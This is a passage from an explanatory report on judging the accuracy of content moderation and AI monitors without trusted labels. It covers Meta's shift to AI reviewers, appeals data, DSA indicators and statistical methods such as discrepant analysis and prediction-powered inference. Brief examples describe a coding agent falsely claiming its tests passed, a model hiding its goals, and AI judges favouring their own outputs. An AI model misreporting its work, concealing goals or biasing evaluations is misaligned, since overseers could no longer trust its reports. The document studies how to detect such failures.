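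The group also advised Facebook to publish the rate at which appeals reverse its decisions, but not as "the sole public metric of accuracy" (quoted in Davy, *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*).

Suppose, for example, that a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 45 of the 900 whose posts did break the rules. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it restores 30 posts. That is 40% of the appealed removals and 3% of all removals, but the platform's error rate was 10%. If the people deciding appeals repeated some of the original reviewers' mistakes, the reversal rate would fall, so a worse appeals process could make the platform look more accurate.

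Changes in the number of reversals can still be informative. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, notes that in late 2024 Meta acted on 66.6 million pieces of content under its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, though the size of the increase is unclear because some people are far more likely to appeal than others.

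For the same reason, a high reversal rate does not mean that a platform gets a similar share of all its decisions wrong. *DSA appeals do they work* (Maynard, 2026) added up the complaints that platforms reported under European rules for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. A few very large services accounted for nearly all of these complaints, and companies define "complaint" differently.

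### Meta's changing labels

Meta published its first global precision figures in December 2025, more than six years after the advisory group had asked for accuracy rates. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and reported that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people had posted. The last figure is much lower than the share of removals that were wrong (fewer than one in ten on Facebook) because it counts the same mistakes as a share of all posts, most of which gave no reason for removal. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter on the two platforms, and 0.1% of even 200 billion is 200 million.

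The same report showed a rise in the prevalence of several kinds of violation, including nudity and graphic violence. Meta attributed this largely to better training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples, so part of the rise came from reviewers recognising violations that earlier labellers would have passed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), a similar change had raised the measured prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook in 2024.

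Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram "appeared to increase" from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and again gave reviewer training and workflow as the reason. If the content had not changed, the new labels were right and the old labellers had raised no false alarms, the old labellers would have recognised only about two-thirds of the violations, measured by views. A tool that found all the violations, judged against their labels, would then have had about a third of its correct finds counted as false alarms.

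Better labelling can also change measured precision even when the platform removes the same posts. If labellers recognise more violations among the removed posts, fewer removals look like mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's rise could reflect better moderation, different labelling or both.

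In March 2026 Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta said that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

That explanation may well be right, but the fall is only about 0.03 percentage points, and labellers could produce the same fall by wrongly marking three fewer harmless views in every 10,000 as violations. To distinguish between the two explanations, Meta would need to publish how much of the labelling AI did and how its labels compared with people's labels on the same posts. Also, if the model that removes posts and the model that labels the samples overlook the same kind of nudity, those posts will stay up without raising measured prevalence.

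### Testing models against senior reviewers

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation. It would also cut back on outside companies that supply human moderators, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than current methods.

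By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that Meta had previously sent to people. Meta aimed to raise this share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. Meta said that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations.

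If reviewers' own labels define the right answer, a model can at best match the reviewers. A company can avoid this limit by having senior reviewers or policy experts supply the reference labels, then scoring both the model and its ordinary reviewers against them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which uses a "golden set" of expert-labelled posts as the benchmark for both people and models.

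A model can beat ordinary reviewers in this test, but it can't beat the senior ones, because any disagreement with them still counts against it. The limit has only moved up a tier. This is a real improvement if the senior reviewers are much more accurate, but their own mistakes can still distort a close comparison. Suppose they are wrong on 5% of posts:

| | Disagrees with senior reviewers | Repeats their mistakes | True error rate |
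|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewers | 15% | 2% | 14% |
| Model | 13% | 4% | 16% |

The percentages are shares of all posts, and the last column is calculated from the formula for agreement between two imperfect raters. The model appears to make about 13% fewer mistakes than the ordinary reviewers, but actually makes more. With these disagreement rates, the two make equally many mistakes if the model's share of repeated mistakes is exactly one percentage point above the ordinary reviewers' share, and the model makes more if the gap is any larger. If the ordinary reviewers' share is higher, the model's lead is larger than it appears.

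Meta's models may have learned some of these mistakes. According to heise online, the company trained them partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and those reviewers may be the same kind of people who supply the reference labels. Ordinary reviewers also learn from senior colleagues, so the models aren't necessarily worse in this respect.

Some of Meta's results are hard to explain as imitation of human reviewers. Meta said one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. A person can usually confirm that a login page is fake once a tool flags it, even if nobody would have found it unaided.

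### What the 13% figure leaves out

A 13% reduction in mistakes may improve precision only slightly. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, a model with 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more correct removals would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 correctly. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. That would still be worthwhile at Meta's scale, especially if the models also cost less.

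Meta has not published how many posts these tests used, how it chose them, the margin of error, the results by language, or how often its senior reviewers agreed with one another. It is also unclear whether the senior reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own, and how much time the ordinary reviewers had. Time matters because a model that outperforms reviewers given a few seconds per post might do worse than the same reviewers given a few minutes.

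Replacing human reviewers can also lower the average error rate while making moderation worse for some groups of users. Suppose 80% of posts are in languages where the model makes 25% fewer mistakes than people, and 20% are in languages where it makes 35% more. If people have the same error rate in both groups, the model makes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as people overall, or 13% fewer.

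Results seem to vary between policies. In March Meta reported that AI had caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people, while reducing the rate of mistakes by over 60%. If that figure is comparable with the later average of 13%, the models must have done much worse on some other kinds of content.

Language is a particular concern. Meta's earlier systems covered around 80 languages, and its new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. A proper test in each new language needs experienced reviewers who understand its slang and know the policy well. Those reviewers are likely to be scarcest in the languages Meta previously left out, so the reference labels may be weakest where users most need a good test.

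### Pinterest's comparison

Pinterest has published more about how it compares models with reviewers, although it uses these models only to measure prevalence, not to remove posts. Dobi and colleagues report that a language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy on posts labelled by policy experts. Its F1 score was within about 0.5% of theirs. F1 combines precision and recall:

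F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool can't get a high F1 score by doing well on only precision or only recall. For example, a tool with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72.

Both of Pinterest's figures are relative differences. If reviewers were 90% accurate, a model that trailed them by 3.2% would be about 87% accurate. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers and models are both good at the task or both poor. A gap of about 0.5% could separate F1 scores of 0.597 and 0.60, or scores of 0.945 and 0.95.

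Dobi and colleagues conclude that the model performs on a par with human review. In their more detailed results for two policies, however, a majority vote of three model labels closed most but not all of the gap with a single human reviewer. Recall also differed by more than ten points between individual models, so a platform can't assume that a result for one model applies to its replacement. Pinterest therefore tests each new version on expert labels and sends people a random sample of the posts that the model labels each day.

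These results don't settle how models compare with moderators in languages other than English. The study of Indian-language answers by Mukherjee and colleagues, described earlier, found that the relationship between human and AI ratings varied greatly by language. But that study concerned the quality of chatbot answers, and its raters were not moderators applying a policy.

### Staff criticism and wrongful restrictions

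Some Meta employees dispute the company's account. According to heise online, they complained internally that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected these criticisms and denied that its main reason for the change was to save money.

In November 2026, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the models often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta responded with its figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, and pointed out that users can appeal.

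Both accounts could be true. Models could make fewer mistakes on average while making more in some languages, and the remaining mistakes could take longer to fix because fewer people are available. Employees see problems that outsiders can't, but they mostly see the cases that reach them. They also have reason to worry about their jobs, just as Meta has reason to present its tests favourably.

Several wrongful restrictions in autumn 2026 drew more attention to the issue. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes cases involving a US Senate candidate, Brazil's president and an American protest movement.

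On 10 October the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It said Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts, and that automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him "future president". The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta denied treating them differently and blamed technical errors. It told the court that, among other measures, people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

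On 17 October, Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes during a national day of protest. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said the company's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

These cases show that Meta's automated systems can make serious mistakes at important moments, but they don't establish an error rate. Journalists hear about problems with a president's account much sooner than problems with a shopkeeper's, and nobody outside Meta knows how many comparable accounts its systems handled correctly. The cases also don't show that people would have done better, since human reviewers make mistakes about political posts too. Some of the faults may not involve the language models that replaced reviewers. A translation error is a different kind of failure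 from a wrong decision about a post, and Meta attributed the No Kings suspension to its security systems.

Brazil's electoral prosecutors made a more testable argument, saying that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation that the errors were merely technical. Checking this would require reviewing a random sample of restrictions and of unrestricted posts from both campaigns to see whether Meta's systems made more mistakes about one campaign than the other.

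### Appeals Centre Europe's 59%

Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, has reviewed a much larger set of decisions. It settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Its experts decide whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes on human rights grounds. Platforms don't have to accept the result.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. Where its experts could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, or in 1,714 of 2,907 cases. The rate depended on the kind of dispute:

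| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59% covers only disputes that passed several stages of selection, so it does not estimate how often platforms are wrong. A person or organisation first had to object to a decision and know that the Centre existed. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and had enough information. In 7,378 cases the platform did not provide the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. The 59% rightly excludes these cases because nobody had examined the content. Including them would have raised the figure to 88%.

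People are also much more likely to dispute a decision that is wrong. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. If people dispute 13 of the 100 wrong decisions and nine of the 900 right ones, a perfect appeals body will overturn 13 of the 22 disputed decisions, or 59%, although the platform's error rate is 10%.

The mix of cases also matters. Nearly half of the cases reviewed concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of these. When a platform failed to provide a post that it had left up, the Centre could often use the user's link, but it couldn't do this for most suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible disputes were about suspensions, but platforms provided the content in very few of them, so the Centre has little evidence on its most common type of complaint.

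Some disagreements may also be about what a policy means, which is up to the platform, and the Centre's experts can make mistakes. But the Centre has identified more than 1,700 decisions that independent reviewers consider wrong, and some form patterns. A platform could examine the hate speech cases to see whether its reviewers or models keep missing the same kinds of attack, such as abuse of Roma people. If they do, comparing the models with those reviewers would not have revealed the problem.

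### Accuracy indicators in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish figures about their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation under Article 15(1)(e). Davy says these indicators are the only measure of quality among the law's reporting requirements, and that what platforms have published under the provision so far is "essentially meaningless".

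Davy's main criticism is that the law mostly asks for counts, such as the number of removals and appeals. A platform can double its removals by catching twice as many violations or by removing a lot of harmless posts, and the count will be the same. People have to judge a sample of the decisions to tell which happened. The accuracy requirement also applies only to automated systems, so readers get no human error rate to compare with the machine's. He traces the problem to the law's drafting, when the European Commission asked companies which figures they already published and ended up with a very similar list.

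The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports to use a common template. The Commission says people can now, for example, compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Accuracy figures still aren't comparable if one platform checks decisions against senior reviewers' labels and another uses successful appeals.

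Davy's statement that Meta does not publish estimates of its precision is also out of date, because Meta's December 2025 report gave precision for both Facebook and Instagram. But those figures would not answer his question about the jump in nudity removals in late 2024. They begin a year later and combine all policies, so a fall in precision on nudity could be hidden by the average. They also combine decisions by people and by machines, although the 2019 advisory group had asked for precision and recall for each.

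Davy suggests other ways to obtain better figures under the same law. The largest platforms must publish yearly assessments of the risks they pose, and regulators could expect them to provide precision and recall figures to support any claim that their moderation works. Approved researchers can also request access to internal data.

The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions, has begun scrutinizing Meta's new system, with early, confidential access to the company's use of language models. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published in October, the Board asked for public advice on how to test and audit such systems, including in languages with little training data. By then, models had been handling about half of Meta's review requests for months.

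## Measuring a tool when no label can be trusted

Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests have passed, and a monitor flags the report as false because the agent had not yet run them. A reviewer reads the same record and lets the report through. The reviewer may have missed the false report, or the monitor may have missed an earlier test run. The reviewer may also have noticed that the report was false but decided it didn't matter, since the tests did pass a minute later.

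When the monitor and the reviewer disagree, the company should correct the label if the reviewer was wrong and fix the monitor if the monitor was wrong. If they were applying different standards, someone has to decide what the policy covers. The agreement score falls by one item in every case, so it doesn't show which response is right.

### Re-examining disagreements

The most direct way to find out is *adjudication*, in which experts re-examine disputed items with more time and better evidence than the reviewers had. For the coding agent, an adjudicator could check the times in the test log or rerun the task.

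Adjudicators should not know which verdict came from the tool, because they might side with a colleague or defer to a tool with a good reputation. Mixing in some items where the tool and the reviewer agreed keeps adjudicators from assuming that every item is disputed. Adjudicators should be free to answer that both verdicts are reasonable, so that a disagreement about standards doesn't count as an error by the tool or the reviewer.

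Hiding the tool's verdict usually means hiding its explanation too. If it points to one line in a very long log, an adjudicator who hasn't seen the explanation may miss the fault just as the reviewer did. As a compromise, the adjudicator can give one verdict before seeing any explanations and a second after reading the case for each side. If the verdicts differ, the company can check whether the adjudicator changed their mind because of a fact in the record or only because of a persuasive argument.

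Adjudication can show which side is right more often. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, an error-free third test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine disputed patients and with the older test on one. The two tests are both right or both wrong on all the other patients, so the new test is right about seven more patients, which makes its accuracy 3.2 percentage points higher. But this doesn't show how accurate either test is, because the nine disputes would be the same whether the tests were both wrong about none of the other patients or about fifty of them.

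### Mistakes that both sides make

In the earlier example of 10,000 records, 100 are bad. The reviewers flagged 60 of them, and Tool Y flagged those 60 and 35 more. Suppose adjudicators re-examine the 35 disputed records and correctly find that all of them are bad. Tool Y then has no false alarms, and its measured precision rises from 63% to its true value of 100%.

The company now knows of 95 bad records. Tool Y flagged all of them, so its measured recall is 100%. Its true recall is 95%, because five more bad records are among the 9,905 that both sides passed and nobody has rechecked.

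This procedure overstates Tool X's performance even more, because Tool X flagged the same 60 records as the reviewers. With no disagreements to adjudicate, it would keep perfect scores if evaluated alone, despite missing 40 bad records. The company can find most of these misses by adjudicating every record that any tool flagged and scoring all the tools against the combined list. Tool X's measured recall then falls to 60/95, or 63%, close to its true recall of 60%. The combined list still omits the five bad records that every tool missed.

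Medical researchers call the practice of rechecking only the disagreements *discrepant analysis*. Some use the third test to overwrite the older test's results and then recalculate the new test's scores. The FDA shows what this does to its example:

| | Against the older test | After rechecking disagreements | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test's overall score | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
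| Share of sick patients it finds | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

The share of sick patients found is now more than 11 points too high, mainly because six sick patients whom both tests missed still count as healthy. The overall score can't fall, since rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA notes that even rechecking by coin toss would raise it. With nine disputes, a coin toss would settle about half in the new test's favor and bring the overall score to about 98%.

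The bias from discrepant analysis usually makes a test look better than it is, according to *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess medical tests without a perfect reference, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) say that researchers typically advise against the method. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of how studies introduce bias.

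Laboratories still use a third test to settle disagreements between two others. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third on samples where they disagreed about any of four viruses, and used the majority result of the three as the reference. Each of the first two tests therefore helped set the standard for its own evaluation. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* took a more careful approach. The third test agreed with the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not change any results, because the third test could also be wrong and they had not run it on the samples where the first two agreed.

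To measure recall properly, adjudicators also have to examine a random sample of the records on which the tool and the reviewers agree. A small sample may contain none of the rare bad records, as with a monitor's unflagged records. If adjudicators examine 1,000 of the 9,905 records that Tool Y and the reviewers both passed, they have a 59% chance of finding none of the five bad ones, which would again put measured recall at 100%.

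All of this assumes the adjudicators are right. An adjudicator with only the reviewers' evidence and training will probably repeat many of their mistakes. The FDA says if the third test isn't a true reference standard, it provides little or no usable information about the new test's performance. Adjudicators therefore need something the reviewers lacked, such as the ability to run the code.

### Estimating error rates without correct labels

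Statisticians have also tried to do without correct labels by estimating how often each rater is wrong from the pattern of everyone's verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979) described a way to do this for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their method is a *latent-class model*, so called because each item's true category is latent, or unobserved.

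For yes-or-no verdicts, the model estimates the share of items that are bad, along with each rater's recall and false alarm rate. It does this in a loop:

1. Guess how likely each item is to be bad, for example from the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Use these guesses to estimate each rater's recall and false alarm rate.
3. Use those rates to improve the guess for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
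4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The usual version assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once an item's true category is fixed. Under that assumption, three raters are enough. A simplified case shows why. Suppose half the items are bad, and each rater is equally accurate on bad and harmless items. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a₁₂ is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This can be rewritten as

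2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Solving for the first rater gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose Ann agrees with Ben on 74% of items and with Cara on 66%, while Ben and Cara agree on 62%. The right-hand side for Ann is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and Ann is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. We don't need to know any correct answers, but we have to assume that the raters are right more often than not.

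With three raters, the full model has seven unknowns: the share of bad items and two rates for each rater. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and seven of the frequencies of those combinations are independent, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns. With two raters, the model has five unknowns and only three independent frequencies, which is too few.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests by using both on two populations with different disease rates. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six unknowns and six independent observed proportions from which to estimate them. A company could try this with a monitor and a reviewer on records from two departments. But if misconduct is harder to spot in one department, the error rates will differ and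 the estimates will be wrong.

### When the raters share mistakes

The independence assumption is the main weakness of latent-class models in oversight work. Suppose the three raters are a tool that never makes a mistake and two of the 80% accurate reviewers from the majority-vote example, who both get the same 10% of items wrong and make their other mistakes independently. The reviewers then agree with each other on 82.2% of items, and each agrees with the tool on 80%. The formula gives these estimates:

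| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | 80% | 90% |
| Tool | 100% | 87% |

The calculation counts the reviewers' shared mistakes as evidence that both are right. It therefore overrates the reviewers, underrates the tool and ranks the reviewers above the tool, although the tool is better.

The company would get no warning of this, because a three-rater model, with seven unknowns and seven facts, can fit the data perfectly even when its central assumption is false. With more raters, the company could test the assumption. Statisticians have also built models that allow for shared mistakes, but these need their own assumptions about how raters share them. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions all fitted the data well but gave different error rates. The FDA therefore recommends reporting the results of several models,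 so that readers can see how much the results vary.

Researchers now use these methods on AI judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to a panel of judges to predict which of the panel's verdicts are likely to be wrong. It also describes a simpler warning sign, vote entropy, which is highest when the panel splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. Vote entropy therefore can't flag a verdict that every judge got wrong.

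Such cases are common enough to matter. On the 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", though that was the correct label for only 16.5% of pairs in the full test. A latent-class model would tend to count a shared bias like this as accuracy.

Hossain and colleagues measured how judges' shared errors affect comparisons between AI systems. Their main panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system came out significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored these errors. They recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data, so even a method meant to avoid trusted labels may still need some to show that it works.

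### Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few trusted labels

A developer who can afford a few trusted labels can use them to correct a large number of cheap verdicts. This is called *prediction-powered inference*:

estimate = average judge verdict on the large sample + average of (trusted label − judge verdict) on the small sample

Suppose a judge marks 80% of 10,000 chatbot answers as correct. Experts then label 200 other answers, chosen at random, and mark 75% of them as correct. The judge marks 82% of the same 200 as correct, so it overestimates accuracy by 7 points. The corrected estimate of the chatbot's accuracy is 80% − 7% = 73%.

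Unlike a latent-class model, this works whatever pattern the judge's mistakes follow, because the small sample measures their average effect directly. However, it corrects only the overall figure and doesn't show which of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong.

The correction matters most when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that such a judge can rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two stronger models get all of those right plus some others. A model that is 85% accurate matches the judge's answers on 95% of questions because it repeats most of the judge's mistakes, while a model that is 95% accurate matches them on only 85%.

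Dorner and colleagues also worked out how many trusted labels a correction can save. For yes-or-no scores, they prove that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the value of the trusted labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 trusted labels are worth at most 267. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth up to about 1,050.

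Their main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. A company that would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even if the judge provides a million verdicts.

This happens because a good model makes few mistakes, and the judge's own mistakes can easily outnumber the ones it finds. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Here are three judges whose verdicts are also right 900 times out of 1,000:

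| Wrong answers the judge catches | Right answers it marks as wrong | Greatest possible value of one trusted label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100 | 1.8 labels |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 1.25 labels |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 1 label |

The judge in the last row approves everything. It is right 90% of the time but saves no labels, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving.

In experiments on exam questions from MMLU and on MT-Bench, the best possible saving was nearly always less than a factor of two, and often much smaller. The clear exception came when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat.

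Larger savings are possible if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. This may apply to some monitoring, since checking whether an agent deleted a database is easier than doing the agent's work.

### If reviewers supply the trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference removes the judge's bias by replacing it with whatever bias the trusted labels have. On average, the judge's verdicts cancel out:

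average judge verdict + (average label − average judge verdict) = average label

In the example of 10,000 records, Tool Y flags 0.95% of records, close to the true misconduct rate of 1%. If the company used its reviewers' labels to correct that estimate, it would become much worse, falling to 0.60% on average, the rate at which the reviewers flag records. More labels from these reviewers would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

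Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A company whose reviewers make systematic mistakes should therefore treat their verdicts as cheap labels that need correcting, and trust only the labels for a small sample that adjudicators have examined with better evidence.

### Asking specialists what is wrong

On some questions, no expert can give the full answer, but several can each rule something out. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They call a label that rules out one option a *complementary label*.

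For each question, the researcher picks one of the K options at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is right. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, the researcher checks whether the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which the model avoided that option. Then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

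When a question has four options, a wrong answer matches the option the specialist ruled out one time in three, and a right answer never does. If the model avoids that option on 90% of questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Complementary labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so the researcher needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to reach the same precision, where A is the model's accuracy. For the model above, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues therefore also combine the two kinds of label, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

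The researchers estimated a model's accuracy on abstracts of medical papers at 70.4% using ordinary labels, 68.8% using complementary labels, and 69.7% using both. No specialists took part. The researchers made the complementary labels from known answers, so the results show that the arithmetic works, but not that real specialists would be reliable.

The method also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If 2% of the complementary labels rule out the right answer, a perfect model choosing among four options will appear only 3 × 0.98 − 2 = 94% accurate. The main appeal of the approach is that specialists may make fewer mistakes when they answer a narrow question in their own field. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for software faults, where the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the fault came from theirs. It would be harder to apply to open-ended questions, such as whether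 a model's reasoning shows bad intentions.

### Screening judges before any expert sees them

Another recent proposal still needs experts but is designed to use less of their time. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five AI judges on 1,200 responses from models trained to coach dental hygiene students. They checked whether each judge's scores were usable, whether three smaller judges scored similarly to two large commercial ones, and whether any judge favoured models from its own family. The researchers have not yet carried out the final stage, in which experts grade a sample.

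Some checks found faults in the judges' scores that a non-expert could recognize. The models had produced 35 responses that ran to the length limit, most of them filled with repeated, unrelated or made-up text. One judge, Granite-4.2-30B, gave these responses an average of 0.98 out of 1 for relevance, almost the same as for ordinary responses. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than ordinary ones.

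Comparing small judges with large ones is less informative, because it is another agreement test. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 responses for invented content, and no other judge flagged 39 of those. It may have caught inventions that the others missed, raised false alarms, or applied a stricter definition of invention. DeShong and colleagues say they can't tell which, and plan to include these responses in the expert review. The experts should also check some responses that no judge flagged, or the review, like discrepant analysis, will miss errors that all the judges share.

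### Using later outcomes

Sometimes events show who was right. A well-known medical example is *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), by Emma Pierson and colleagues. Radiologists use X-rays to grade the severity of knee arthritis. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade, possibly because of something outside the knee, such as stress.

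Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict the patients' reports of pain from the X-rays, rather than to copy the radiologists' grades. The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grades left out.

A model trained to match the grades would have learned to ignore that information, and the better model would have scored lower on a test of agreement with radiologists. The grading system itself may leave out features that matter to patients, so the result does not show that radiologists misapplied it. Patients can judge their own pain better than any radiologist can, which made their reports a good yardstick for this question, but their reports would be a poorer guide to whether a knee contains a tumour.

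Some oversight questions have outcomes of this kind, though most outcomes reveal only part of the answer:

| Question | Possible outcome | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program contain a fault? | It crashes or loses data | Faults that nobody has triggered |
| Did the agent leak a password? | An outsider uses it | Leaks that nobody has exploited |
| Is this message a scam? | People report losing money | Victims who never notice or report it |
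| Does this comment break the hate speech policy? | None that settles it | The policy's meaning, which its authors decide |
| Is this model hiding its goals? | It acts on them | A model that is still waiting |

Acting on a tool's verdict can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a monitor blocks a dangerous command, nobody sees the damage the command would have done. If engineers fix every program that a tool flags, those programs will rarely fail, and the tool's warnings will look like false alarms. A company can avoid this by running a new tool on last year's code changes and comparing its verdicts with the failures that followed. It could also run blocked commands in an isolated copy of its systems.

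Outcomes are most useful for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to tolerate. For example, a bank can learn from thousands of disputed payments. But a company can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether its monitor would catch it, so it has to rely more on planted faults and expert judgement.

### Why people should stay in the test

Human reviewers are often wrong, but replacing them with AI models that check one another can also introduce errors, because models can be biased towards their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models scored their own outputs higher than other outputs, although human annotators judged them to be of equal quality.

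Later research, which DeShong and colleagues cite, linked a model's preference for its own writing to how familiar the text is to it, so a model might also favour the writing of similar models. If a company let such a model choose between a report the model wrote and a slightly better one by a person, the company could end up with the worse report, and a similar model checking the choice might agree with it.

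Epoch's staff decided which work was better, and they may favour work that resembles their own. But they were judging whether it met their own organisation's standard, which is partly theirs to set. The result doesn't show that people would beat models at finding a hidden fault in a program.

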